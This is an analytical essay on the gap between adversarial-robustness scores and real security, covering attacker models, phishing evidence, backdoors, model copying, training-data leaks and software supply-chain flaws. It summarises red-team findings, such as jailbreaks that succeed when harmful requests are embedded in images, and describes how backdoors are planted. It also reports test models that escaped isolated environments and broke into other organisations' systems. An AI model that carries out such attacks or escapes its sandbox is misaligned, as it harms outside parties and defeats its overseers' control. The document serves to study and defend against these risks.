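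The reply is much weaker for the language-model defences. In prompt injection, the attacker can usually choose any words, so a new injection is still within the threat model. A designer could limit the claim to stopping the attacks on a published list. That claim might be true, but it would be of little use to the owner of an email assistant, because a stranger can write a message that is not on the list.

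MELON shows that a narrower claim can also fail. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing what its hidden run will ask the model to do. If its designers claimed protection only against attackers who lack that knowledge, the 95% success rate for fully informed attackers would not count against the claim, but the 76% rate for uninformed attackers still would.

Gilmer and colleagues go further and conclude that, unless the defender is sure what attackers can do, greater robustness "has no clear relationship to security". The later experiments support a weaker conclusion. ImageNet-UA and the 2026 ImageNet results show that training against small changes can help against other attacks, sometimes a great deal. But when two models have almost the same ℓ∞ score, one can still score four times as high as the other under ℓ1 attacks, so the owner of a spam filter has to test it against other attacks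 to find out how well it resists them.

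## Do the tested attacks resemble those an attacker would choose?

The standard test of an image classifier gives the attacker an image from the test set and allows changes only within the budget ε. A spammer, by contrast, can send a filter any picture that carries the advertisement. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would face the test's restriction and could not find a convincing one.

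### Why a higher score may not make an attack harder

Their argument has four steps:

1. A robustness score holds under fixed rules. The attacker starts from a randomly drawn image and may change it by at most ε.
2. Real attackers need not keep those rules.
3. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal, which may not involve machine learning at all.
4. A higher score therefore need not make a real attack any harder.

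Anyone can check a test's rules by reading them, but what real attackers can do and what they find easiest are questions of fact. Gilmer and colleagues answered these questions mostly with examples, but later researchers have collected some evidence.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model, from the most restricted to the least.

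| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can see (indistinguishable) | None that they found convincing |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content (content-preserving) | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would look or sound real to a person (non-suspicious) | A banned visitor walks past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
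| Anything that carries a required payload (content-constrained) | A spammer sends an advertisement, or a criminal sends working malware |
| Anything at all (unconstrained) | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The ℓp tests come closest to the first row but still fit it badly. Moving a whole image one pixel to the left is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any ℓp norm. In the other rows, ε is of little use. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate an ugly border. Spammers often compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

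An attacker may still prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot find an invisible change that works can try a visible one.

### The knocked-over stop sign

Researchers have often justified defences against small changes with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the model in a real car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not its classifier resists small changes.

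A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could print a number plate that confuses the plate reader, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat both the plate reader and a human reviewer.

These are sketches, as the paper says, not records of what criminals did. The stop sign example may also exaggerate the advantage of crude methods, because an attacker has to knock over each sign separately and somebody will soon put it back up, whereas resending a picture that fools a spam filter takes almost no effort.

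### The test set attack

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Every defence in their survey was open to this attack, because each made some errors on unaltered images.

Many defences also increase the number of errors on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, the model with ordinary training mislabels 5.22% of these images, so an attacker who submits them at random will find a mistake after about 19 on average. The most robust ℓ∞ model mislabels 6.32%, which lowers the average to about 16, and the 2019 model mislabels 10.31%, which lowers it to about ten. Both defended models are easier to attack in this way than the undefended model, even though the undefended model's robust accuracy is zero.

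People without expertise do something similar. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some pictures were staged, such as a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but others showed ordinary objects such as a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Most of the paper's authors conclude that designers should assume any loss of ordinary accuracy makes a system less secure, because a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, also an author, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, which depends instead on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. For example, the one-step gradient attack FGSM produces a single altered version of each image.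 Together these versions occupy no volume, just as a line has no area, but most undefended models get them wrong.

Goodfellow's objection is strong. The test set attack produces whatever mistake the model happens to make, while a spammer needs to get one particular advertisement through. A method that works on almost any picture is more useful to the spammer than a one-in-19 chance with a random picture. The test set attack is also useless against a system that blocks an account after a few bad inputs. Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is a real drawback, but it does not always outweigh protection against a reliable attack.

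### How common attackers must be for a defence to pay

Goodfellow would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers are present. If q is the share of inputs that come from attackers, c the accuracy on ordinary inputs and r the accuracy under attack, the overall accuracy is

(1 − q)c + qr.

A defended model usually has a lower c and a higher r than an undefended one. The two are equally accurate when

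q = (loss in c)/(loss in c + gain in r).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that compares the overall accuracy of three models as the frequency of attacks varies. A model defended with adversarial logit pairing is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. The third model has better clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model and withstands attacks better than the undefended one, but it is never the best choice, because one of the other two has higher overall accuracy however often attackers are present. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy or only at robust accuracy would miss this.

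The same formula gives a break-even point of 7.9% for the 2019 CIFAR-10 model and 1.5% for the 2024 leader, each compared with the model that had ordinary training. By this measure, the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy has improved a lot. Both percentages are probably too low, because a stronger attack could reduce the measured robust accuracy, and the undefended model in the comparison is not the most accurate one available. Correcting for either would raise the break-even point.

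The formula weights all mistakes equally. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) allows the weights to differ. It assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Suppose all mistakes are weighted equally, 1% of inputs are attacks, and an ordinary model is 95% accurate on the rest. The robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, which is 0.95 percentage points lower.

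If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, Raff and colleagues' equation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. They say the difference in cost can be much greater. When a bank makes an ordinary lending mistake, the borrower may still repay or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

They nevertheless advise most companies not to build robust models, partly because training them can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They also expect few attacks, having found limited evidence of them in the real world. Their introduction cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to produce racist messages by hand, without any special algorithm.

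Raff and colleagues also argue that measures outside machine learning can often deal with the risk. They combine three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and label each combination realistic, unrealistic, impractical or solvable. In the solvable cases, an attack could happen, but readily available techniques can prevent most of the harm without a robust model. For instance, cryptographic signatures can reduce the risk of tampering with training data.

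The recommendation depends heavily on the rate of attack, which a company can only guess and which may change. Attacks on a filter may be rare this year and become much more common after somebody publishes an easy way to get past it.

### What phishers did to a commercial detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the logs of a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos. In July 2022 it was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages, which imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites, until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

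The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13). None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain how these pages were made. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude any attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence. The researchers selected pages by eye and could easily have missed changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

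A later study of phishing detectors, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found a similar mixture of attacks. Some attackers removed logos or imitated harmless ones, but others directly attacked the detector's chain of models. Real attackers therefore sometimes target the model, even if their methods differ from those in an ℓp test.

Which attacks take little effort also depends on the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which competitors tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past all seven detectors.

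| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably with little human work |

The contest rewarded using few queries, so the winners used their time and expertise to reduce the number they needed. They also waited to see how their rivals were doing, so 42 days is an overestimate of how long they worked. A criminal who didn't need to limit queries might prefer the fourth team's method. An attempt budget k measures only one of the resources an attack requires.

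### What access attackers have

Many tests assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in one of their projects. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box evasion attack.

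They also compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Respondents whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |

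The other 19.1% did not answer. Eight of the 11 attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents gave as their limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. The attacks can still do harm, since about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, and more than half of those set no limit. The researchers also found that all six kinds of attack they studied, including evasion, poisoning and model theft, were possible against some of the systems.

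The survey counts projects, so a model with a billion users weighs the same as one with a hundred. It also records only the access that respondents knew about. Nearly half said they further trained models they took from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker can prepare attacks on it and hope they also work on the company's version. The 4.1% therefore leaves out some attackers who know a lot about the model.

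Other parts of a system can reduce this access. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defence against spam, in which the models that classify content are the last of four layers. The earlier layers check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and abnormal behaviour. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, so they learn much less from the response than an attacker learns from the answers in a black-box test.

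### Why incident counts are too low

In August 2022 the public AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Later papers have often cited the work of Apruzzese and others as evidence about real attackers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) refers to their failure to identify an attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. Neither passage reports a new search for attackers, so the repetition makes the finding look better established than it is.

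*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) says that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their production systems in the previous three years. This list of targets does not show how many of the attackers were criminals and how many were researchers.

Every count of this kind omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported, so we can't infer from a few reports among 1,600 how many attacks took place. A successful evasion attack raises no alarm because it makes the detector treat something harmful as harmless. A company that does notice an attack has little reason to tell the public. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how easily they could detect an attack, but the answers contained too little information to analyse.

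A test that uses gradients can still be relevant to attackers who don't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient attack but notes that a criminal could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would take longer but could exploit the same weakness.

### The case for studying small changes

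Mangal and colleagues, who defend research on ℓp robustness, acknowledge that critics consider the ℓp attacker both too weak and too strong. Real attackers can make larger changes than the ℓp attacker, but few can set every pixel value in an image exactly as they like. For example, a person who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not control the exact pixel values that a car's camera records.

Their main reply is that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A spammer who can send any picture can also send one with a tiny change, so a filter that fails against tiny changes must also fail against an equally knowledgeable attacker who has more freedom. A low ℓp score is therefore informative about the worst case even when the test's rules are unrealistic. A high score does not show that a model will withstand an attacker with more freedom, as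 the digit classifier showed when it failed after someone drew a line across the image.

They also argue that nobody can write a formula for similarity of meaning, for example one that determines whether an altered photograph still shows the same person. A norm is a poor substitute, but researchers can calculate it. Gilmer and colleagues agree that there is no obvious function for this. They suggest choosing several kinds of change that plainly preserve the content and testing the model on some that were left out of training. The ImageNet-UA test follows a similar idea.

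Other reasons for the research have little to do with attackers. Mangal and colleagues value robustness partly because it encourages a model to rely on features that people would consider relevant. They describe a classifier that recognises dogs by the tennis balls in the pictures and so fails when a cat is pictured with a ball. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow defends the study of small changes as basic research that may later help security. His co-authors do not dispute this, but they criticise papers that present a better ℓp score as better security without naming a system that anyone would attack in that way.

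### How far the criticism applies to language models

Tests of language models mostly avoid the problem of unrealistically small changes. In a jailbreak, the user can type anything, which puts the attacker in the last row of the table of freedoms. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes the whole email. If the office worker also reads it, the email may need to look innocent, but it does not have to resemble any particular original.

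The choice of attack affects what a test finds. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team up to October 2024. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts text and images usually refused harmful requests when the team typed them, but often complied when the team put them in an image. A test that used only typed requests would have missed the more effective method. In another operation, the team extracted private user data by combining several handwritten injections.

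Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them. Their own operations show what works for professional testers, so their evidence about what real attackers do comes largely from the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues. They also observe that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than strings computed with gradients. However, a criminal with a valuable jailbreak has good reason not to share it on a forum.

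The strongest known attacks on image classifiers use gradients, while real attackers seem to prefer crude tricks. Attacks that people write against language models, however, are both realistic and strong, since the human contestants organised by Nasr and colleagues succeeded where an automated search failed. A contest among skilled people is therefore a better guide to the email assistant's security than a fixed list of prompts or a gradient search alone.

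An attacker looking for the easiest route to a goal may not need to attack the tested model. If one model refuses to help a scammer, the scammer can switch to a model with weaker safeguards or write the message without help. The first model's resistance to jailbreaks, measured as a low attack success rate, then keeps its developer from assisting in the scam but may do little to protect the victims. A stranger who wants the worker's contract files has fewer alternatives because the files are in one place, but could still try to steal the worker's password, which injection tests don't cover.

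Incidents involving language models are at least as hard to count as those involving classifiers. A jailbreak may take place in a conversation that only the user and the provider can see, and a worker whose assistant has forwarded a file may never find out. A low number of published cases is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is safe.

Attackers may not keep using simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that attackers preferred them because most models at the time were easy to jailbreak, so attacks that took more effort were unnecessary. If defences against simple methods improve, then by the same reasoning attackers with enough at stake will put in the effort to use stronger ones. The low success rates reported for Claude Opus 5 suggest that some models already take more effort to jailbreak. Testing only the methods that criminals use today would then miss stronger attacks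 that they may try next.

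## Which security failures can a robustness score miss or make worse?

Stronger attacks would improve a robustness test, but the score would still miss some failures. A thief who signs in with the office worker's password can tell the email assistant to send the contract files anywhere. The assistant is doing what a signed-in user asked, so nobody has tricked it and its attack success rate stays the same.

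Breaking into the server hosting a model would not change the model's robustness score. A backdoor alters the model's parameters, but the score still looks normal if no test input contains the trigger.

### Poisoning and backdoors

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews how defences against one risk to a machine-learning model affect other risks. It explains that an attacker can plant a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair a trigger with a wrong label.

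Suppose a bright yellow square in the corner of a picture triggers a backdoor in the assistant's spam filter. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only changes that are too small to draw the square. A test with that budget might still find the backdoor by accident if a very faint square also triggered it. A jailbreak test will miss a backdoor in a language model if none of the test prompts contains the trigger phrase.

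A model can perform usefully and still contain hidden behaviour. Many owners plant such behaviour on purpose, as a watermark. They add unusual examples to the training data so that the model responds to them in a distinctive way. If a rival's model responds in the same way, it is probably a copy. Duddu and colleagues note that most watermarking schemes rely on poisoning, and that the watermarked models lose some accuracy. A buyer is unlikely to notice the loss without a clean version of the same model for comparison.

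Poisoning can also make a model less accurate overall. Wen and colleagues, whose work the review covers, designed poisoned data that does this even to adversarially trained models. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage but not its cause.

A developer can test whether the usual data checks would catch a backdoor by planting a harmless one in a copy of the training data. Many of these checks look for outliers, records that differ from most of the data, so poisoned records are harder to spot when the data already contains many rare cases. Deleting every outlier would also remove genuine records, often from minority groups. A buyer who receives only the finished model can't run this test and has to ask where the model and its training data came from.

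### Copied models

An attacker can train a copy of a model using only the model's correct answers, so a test that counts wrong or forbidden answers would not detect the copying.

A robust model may even be easier to copy. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarially trained models were easier to copy than ordinary ones. The experiment did not show why, but they suggest that a robust model gives the same answer for all inputs close to a given one, so an attacker needs fewer queries. Explanations of a model's decisions can also help attackers copy it. For example, some services show rejected applicants the smallest change that would have led to approval, and attackers can use these explanations to make an accurate copy with fewer queries.

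A tester with the same access as a customer can measure the risk that someone will copy a model by training a copy with a fixed number of queries and checking how often it agrees with the original on new inputs. Repeating the test with more queries shows how many a useful copy requires.

Evtimov and colleagues observed that designers of machine-learning systems preferred to keep their designs secret, but warned that even well-guarded secrets leak. If an attacker obtains the parameters, the relevant robustness score is the white-box score, which may be much lower than the black-box score.

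### Leaked training data

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, which is what makes membership inference possible. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured this with a guessing test. The attacker receives a record that has a 50% chance of coming from the training set and has to decide whether it did. If A is the share of correct guesses, then

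membership-inference advantage = 2 × (A − 0.5).

An attacker's advantage equals the share of training records they correctly identify minus the share of other records they wrongly claim were in the training set. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero, and one who is always right has an advantage of 100%.

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Two of the study's CIFAR-10 models, trained with different kinds of adversarial training, had almost the same robust accuracy (46.6% and 46.5%) and clean accuracies within a point of each other. But the attacker's advantage was 51.3% against one and 34.2% against the other.

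An average can also hide a much higher risk to some people. When Song and colleagues used their strongest attack on the first of these models, the attacker guessed correctly for 69% of the car pictures and 91% of the cat pictures. In a medical dataset, patients with unusual conditions could be much more exposed than the average patient, because models tend to memorise unusual records.

According to Duddu and colleagues, generative models such as language models sometimes reproduce whole passages of training data word for word, especially if the models are large or the data contains duplicates. A developer who knows what was in the training data can check for this by counting how many known passages the model reproduces. A membership test also needs some records that were in the training data and some comparable ones that were not, so an outside buyer can rarely run either test well.

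### A compromised training package

PyTorch Lightning is a popular open-source package for training models. Developers install it from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 with hidden code that collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on.

*PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory from the package's maintainers. They told users to assume their systems might be compromised, replace any exposed keys, rebuild the affected machines and return to version 2.6.1.

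The malicious code was designed to steal credentials, and stealing a developer's keys does not change the model the developer is training. A model trained on an affected machine could therefore have the same robust accuracy as one trained on a clean machine, even if the attacker had the keys to its training data.

The usual check is a dependency scan, which compares the packages in a product with a list of known problems and so misses any that haven't been listed yet. The maintainers published their advisory on the day of the attack, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) is dated a week later and the OSV entry two months later. OSV lists only version 2.6.3 as affected, although the advisory above that list names both affected versions.

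Both databases list the problem under "pytorch-lightning", while Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* analyses "lightning", a related package with more than 11 million downloads a month. A firm should therefore search for both names.

A scan may also come too late. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* warns that the malicious versions have probably done damage on any machine that downloaded them. A firm can get an earlier warning by first running each new version on an isolated machine that holds only fake credentials and checking whether the package tries to collect or send them.

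### Flaws in the server

vLLM is open-source software that runs language models on a server and handles requests to them. In versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, an attacker could combine two flaws to take control of the server.

NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published in February 2026, explains that vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Computers place programs' data at random addresses to make attacks harder, but the leaked address reduced the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then run commands on the server by exploiting a separate flaw in the software that decodes images and video.

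Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the vulnerability's severity 9.8 out of 10 because the attacker needs no account and no help from a user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that, by default, vLLM does not require authentication, and that the attack can work even if the operator enables access keys.

An attacker can send an image or video file that does its damage while the server is decoding it. The model's robustness is irrelevant to this attack because the model hasn't received any pixels yet. Robustness tests normally skip the product's decoder and give pixel values directly to the model, so their scores don't cover this failure.

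The case is less serious than the Lightning attack in one respect, because NIST and Red Hat describe what an attacker could do but do not report that anyone has done it. An installation is at risk only if it runs an affected version and accepts images or video from people the operator does not trust. A tester can check the versions of vLLM and the decoder, then send malformed files to a test copy of the server and see whether it crashes or reveals internal information.

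A model's files can also endanger the server that loads them. GitLab lists another vLLM flaw that let Python code stored with a model run when the server started, even if the operator had not agreed to run it. Somebody who tampered with those files could attack the server without changing the model's parameters. A tester can check for this by inspecting a downloaded model for executable code and first loading it on an isolated machine.

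### False surroundings

Some attackers change what a camera or microphone picks up without touching the files or the software. Evtimov and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Nassi and colleagues, who projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings on and around a road. The projections could make a self-driving car stop or leave its lane.

A car can mistake a projected stop sign for a real one even when its classifier correctly labels the image "stop sign". Robust accuracy does not measure this mistake because it only compares the model's output with the image's label. Similarly, a voice assistant can correctly transcribe a recording of its owner and then obey it as if the owner were speaking.

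Evtimov and colleagues found that the checks meant to reject invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected, partly because there were too few examples. The standard dataset for detecting fake speech had only 18,000 recordings, while one used for transcription had more than 65,000. An evaluator can test the checks by giving the complete system real and fake versions of the same thing, then counting the fakes it accepts and the real ones it rejects.

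### Stolen credentials

Whoever published the malicious Lightning packages probably used stolen credentials, though it isn't certain how they got them. Safety found that the releases appeared to bypass the project's automated release process and that the evidence is consistent with someone using valid publishing credentials. The attacker could have taken these from a leaked access token, a maintainer's account or a maintainer's computer. Sonatype says more firmly that someone compromised the publisher's account. In their own advisory, last updated on 12 May, the maintainers say the cause was still under investigation.

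An attacker with the right credentials could release a new version of the email assistant in the same way. Customers would then be using the attacker's version, but the developer's robustness scores would have been measured on the old one.

The security team can compare each published release with the developer's build records to expose any release that bypassed the normal process. It can also use a test account from an unfamiliar computer to see whether anyone notices and how quickly staff can block the account.

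### Excessive permissions and failures without an attacker

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an injected message can make the assistant add a false entry to the worker's calendar. Two versions of the assistant may have the same attack success rate even though only one can also send files to strangers, because the benchmark never tests that permission. A tester can look for unnecessary permissions by signing in with the assistant's account, trying actions that its job does not require, and recording which ones work.

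Too much access can be harmful even when nobody is attacking. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the incidents occurred in six of 141,006 test runs. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic said outside companies had misconfigured the test environments.

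An attack success rate would not count these incidents, because nobody attacked the models. The organisers could have found the configuration error by checking before each test whether a program inside the environment could reach the internet. That check would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so testers also need to monitor what leaves the environment during a run.

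Other failures can happen without an attacker or an autonomous agent. The assistant might misunderstand a request and send the contract files to the wrong person named Smith. This breaches confidentiality just as an attack would. Testing the assistant on ordinary tasks, with several similar names in the contact list, could reveal the problem.

Old models can also remain in use after the developer releases a replacement. Evtimov and colleagues found that systems which store a model's outputs sometimes had to keep the old version running until the new one had processed enough data, so known weaknesses could remain for a long time. A robust accuracy published for the new model does not apply to the old one still running beside it. An inventory of the models in use would show whether the old one is still running.

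The table summarises these failures.

| Failure | Why the scores may not change | Case or experiment | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | No test input contains the trigger | Watermarks that owners plant in their models | Plant a harmless backdoor and see whether data checks find it |
| Model extraction | The copied answers can all be correct | Theft of adversarially trained models | Train a copy with a fixed number of queries |
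| Leaked training data | The scores do not compare training records with others | Two CIFAR-10 models with almost equal robust accuracy | Try to identify known training records |
| Compromised package | Stealing keys does not change the model | PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Scan dependencies and run new versions in isolation |
| Flaw in serving software | The attack happens before the model runs | vLLM, February 2026 | Check versions and send malformed files to a test server |
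| False surroundings | The model gives the right label for a fake object | Road signs projected in front of a car | Present real and fake versions to the whole system |
| Stolen credentials | The system obeys an authorised account | Probably the PyTorch Lightning releases | Compare releases with build records and misuse a test account |
| Excessive permissions | The benchmark does not use the extra permissions | Internet access in Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Try unnecessary actions from the system's own account |
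| Failure without an attacker | There is no attack to count | Agents that entered outside systems, 2026 | Monitor agents and test ordinary tasks |

### How robust training can expose training data

A defence that raises robust accuracy can also make membership inference easier. Song and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained using six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and the other three trained models so that their robustness could be certified.

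For each dataset, the table compares the undefended model with the defended model that leaked the most. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Dataset | Advantage, undefended | Advantage, most exposed defended model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.7% | 52.1% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 29.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 51.3% | 3.5 |

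These are the largest increases, and some defences leaked much less. On Yale Face, the ratio of 4.5 came from a certified defence, while the highest ratio for adversarial training was 3.2.

The leak occurs because the models are much more robust to changes in their training images than to changes in new images. The most exposed CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 96.1% on its training images and 46.6% on test images. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. This rule correctly identifies 96.1% of the training images and wrongly flags 46.6% of the others, which gives an advantage of 49.5%. The researchers' attack, which also used the model's confidence, did only slightly better, at 51.3%.

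A developer can therefore roughly estimate the minimum leak by running the robustness test on both the training images and the test images. The gap between the two robust accuracies equals the advantage an attacker gets from this simple rule.

Even with a large advantage, the attacker may still be unable to tell whether any one record was in the training set. Suppose the attacker checks 10,000 images, of which only 100 were in the training set. The rule will pick out about 96 of those 100, but also about 4,600 of the others, so only about 2% of the images it picks out will have been in the training set. The danger is greater if the attacker already has reason to suspect that a particular person's record was included, or if the model reacts unusually strongly to that record.

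The leak grew with the strength of the defence. For CIFAR-10 models trained against budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the attacker guessed correctly 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7% of the time. Adversarial training also increased the leak outside image classification, roughly doubling the attacker's advantage on data from smartphone motion sensors, from 10.7% to 20.3%.

All six defences increased the leak on Yale Face, but the three certified defences did not do so on Fashion-MNIST. Song and colleagues explain that these models fitted even their training data poorly, so they leaked less about it. To check this, the researchers trained a model with a certified defence on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which it could fit more easily. The attacker's accuracy was 71.5% without the defence and as much as 78.5% with it.

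Another exception, more useful to developers, came from adding a term to the training loss that discouraged the model from treating altered and unaltered images differently. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised robust accuracy on test images from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut the advantage from 29.0% to 3.0%, compared with 14.2% for the undefended model. Clean accuracy fell by about four points. On Yale Face, the same method also improved robustness and reduced the advantage, but the advantage was still more than twice the undefended model's.

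Song and colleagues leave open whether robustness and privacy must conflict. Their Fashion-MNIST result is good evidence that they need not, since one model was both more robust and more private than the undefended model. The privacy loss seems to come from robustness that does not extend beyond the training images. In later theoretical work cited by Duddu and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues proved that more training data reduces the privacy leak from adversarial training.

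Newer models may therefore leak less. The leading ℓ∞ model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.7% on test images. Even if it resisted every attack on its training images, the simple rule would have an advantage of only about 26%. A more sophisticated attack could do better, so a developer would still need to run a full membership test.

### When defences conflict

Duddu and colleagues suggest that many conflicts between defences have two related causes, overfitting and the memorisation of particular records. They measure overfitting as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They measure memorisation by how much more likely the model is to label a record correctly if that record was in the training data.

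They identify factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of training data, the size of the model and the distance between the training records and the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. They expect a conflict when the defence and another risk depend on the same factor, and the defence moves that factor in the direction that makes the risk worse.

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. The model then treats training records and other records more alike, which should make membership inference harder. But the training records also end up closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change to an input can cause an error, and evasion attacks should succeed more often.

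The table gives some results from the studies that Duddu and colleagues reviewed.

| Measure | What it is for | What it can make worse | Exception or added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resisting altered inputs | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, model theft, unequal accuracy between classes | It can help to disprove a false accusation of model theft |
| Removing outliers from training data | Resisting poisoning | Membership inference for the records that remain, unfairness to minorities | Detecting outliers can also help against altered inputs |
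| Differential privacy | Protecting training records | Altered inputs, unequal accuracy between groups | Some settings may improve robustness |
| Explaining decisions to users | Making models easier to check | Altered inputs, membership inference, model theft | Explanations can help to reveal unfair behaviour |

Removing outliers can expose other people because the remaining records include new outliers. If a hospital deletes the most unusual patients from its training data and retrains the model, patients who were less unusual become easier to identify.

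Making a model robust can also make stolen copies of it harder to detect. Some owners detect copies by finding inputs that fool their own model and checking whether the same inputs fool the suspect model. Such inputs are harder to find when the owner's model is robust.

The evidence on whether differential privacy improves robustness is mixed. One study in the review found that it can make models robust to altered inputs if the developer chooses suitable settings. Another found that some of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, so testing only with gradient attacks could hide a conflict between privacy and robustness.

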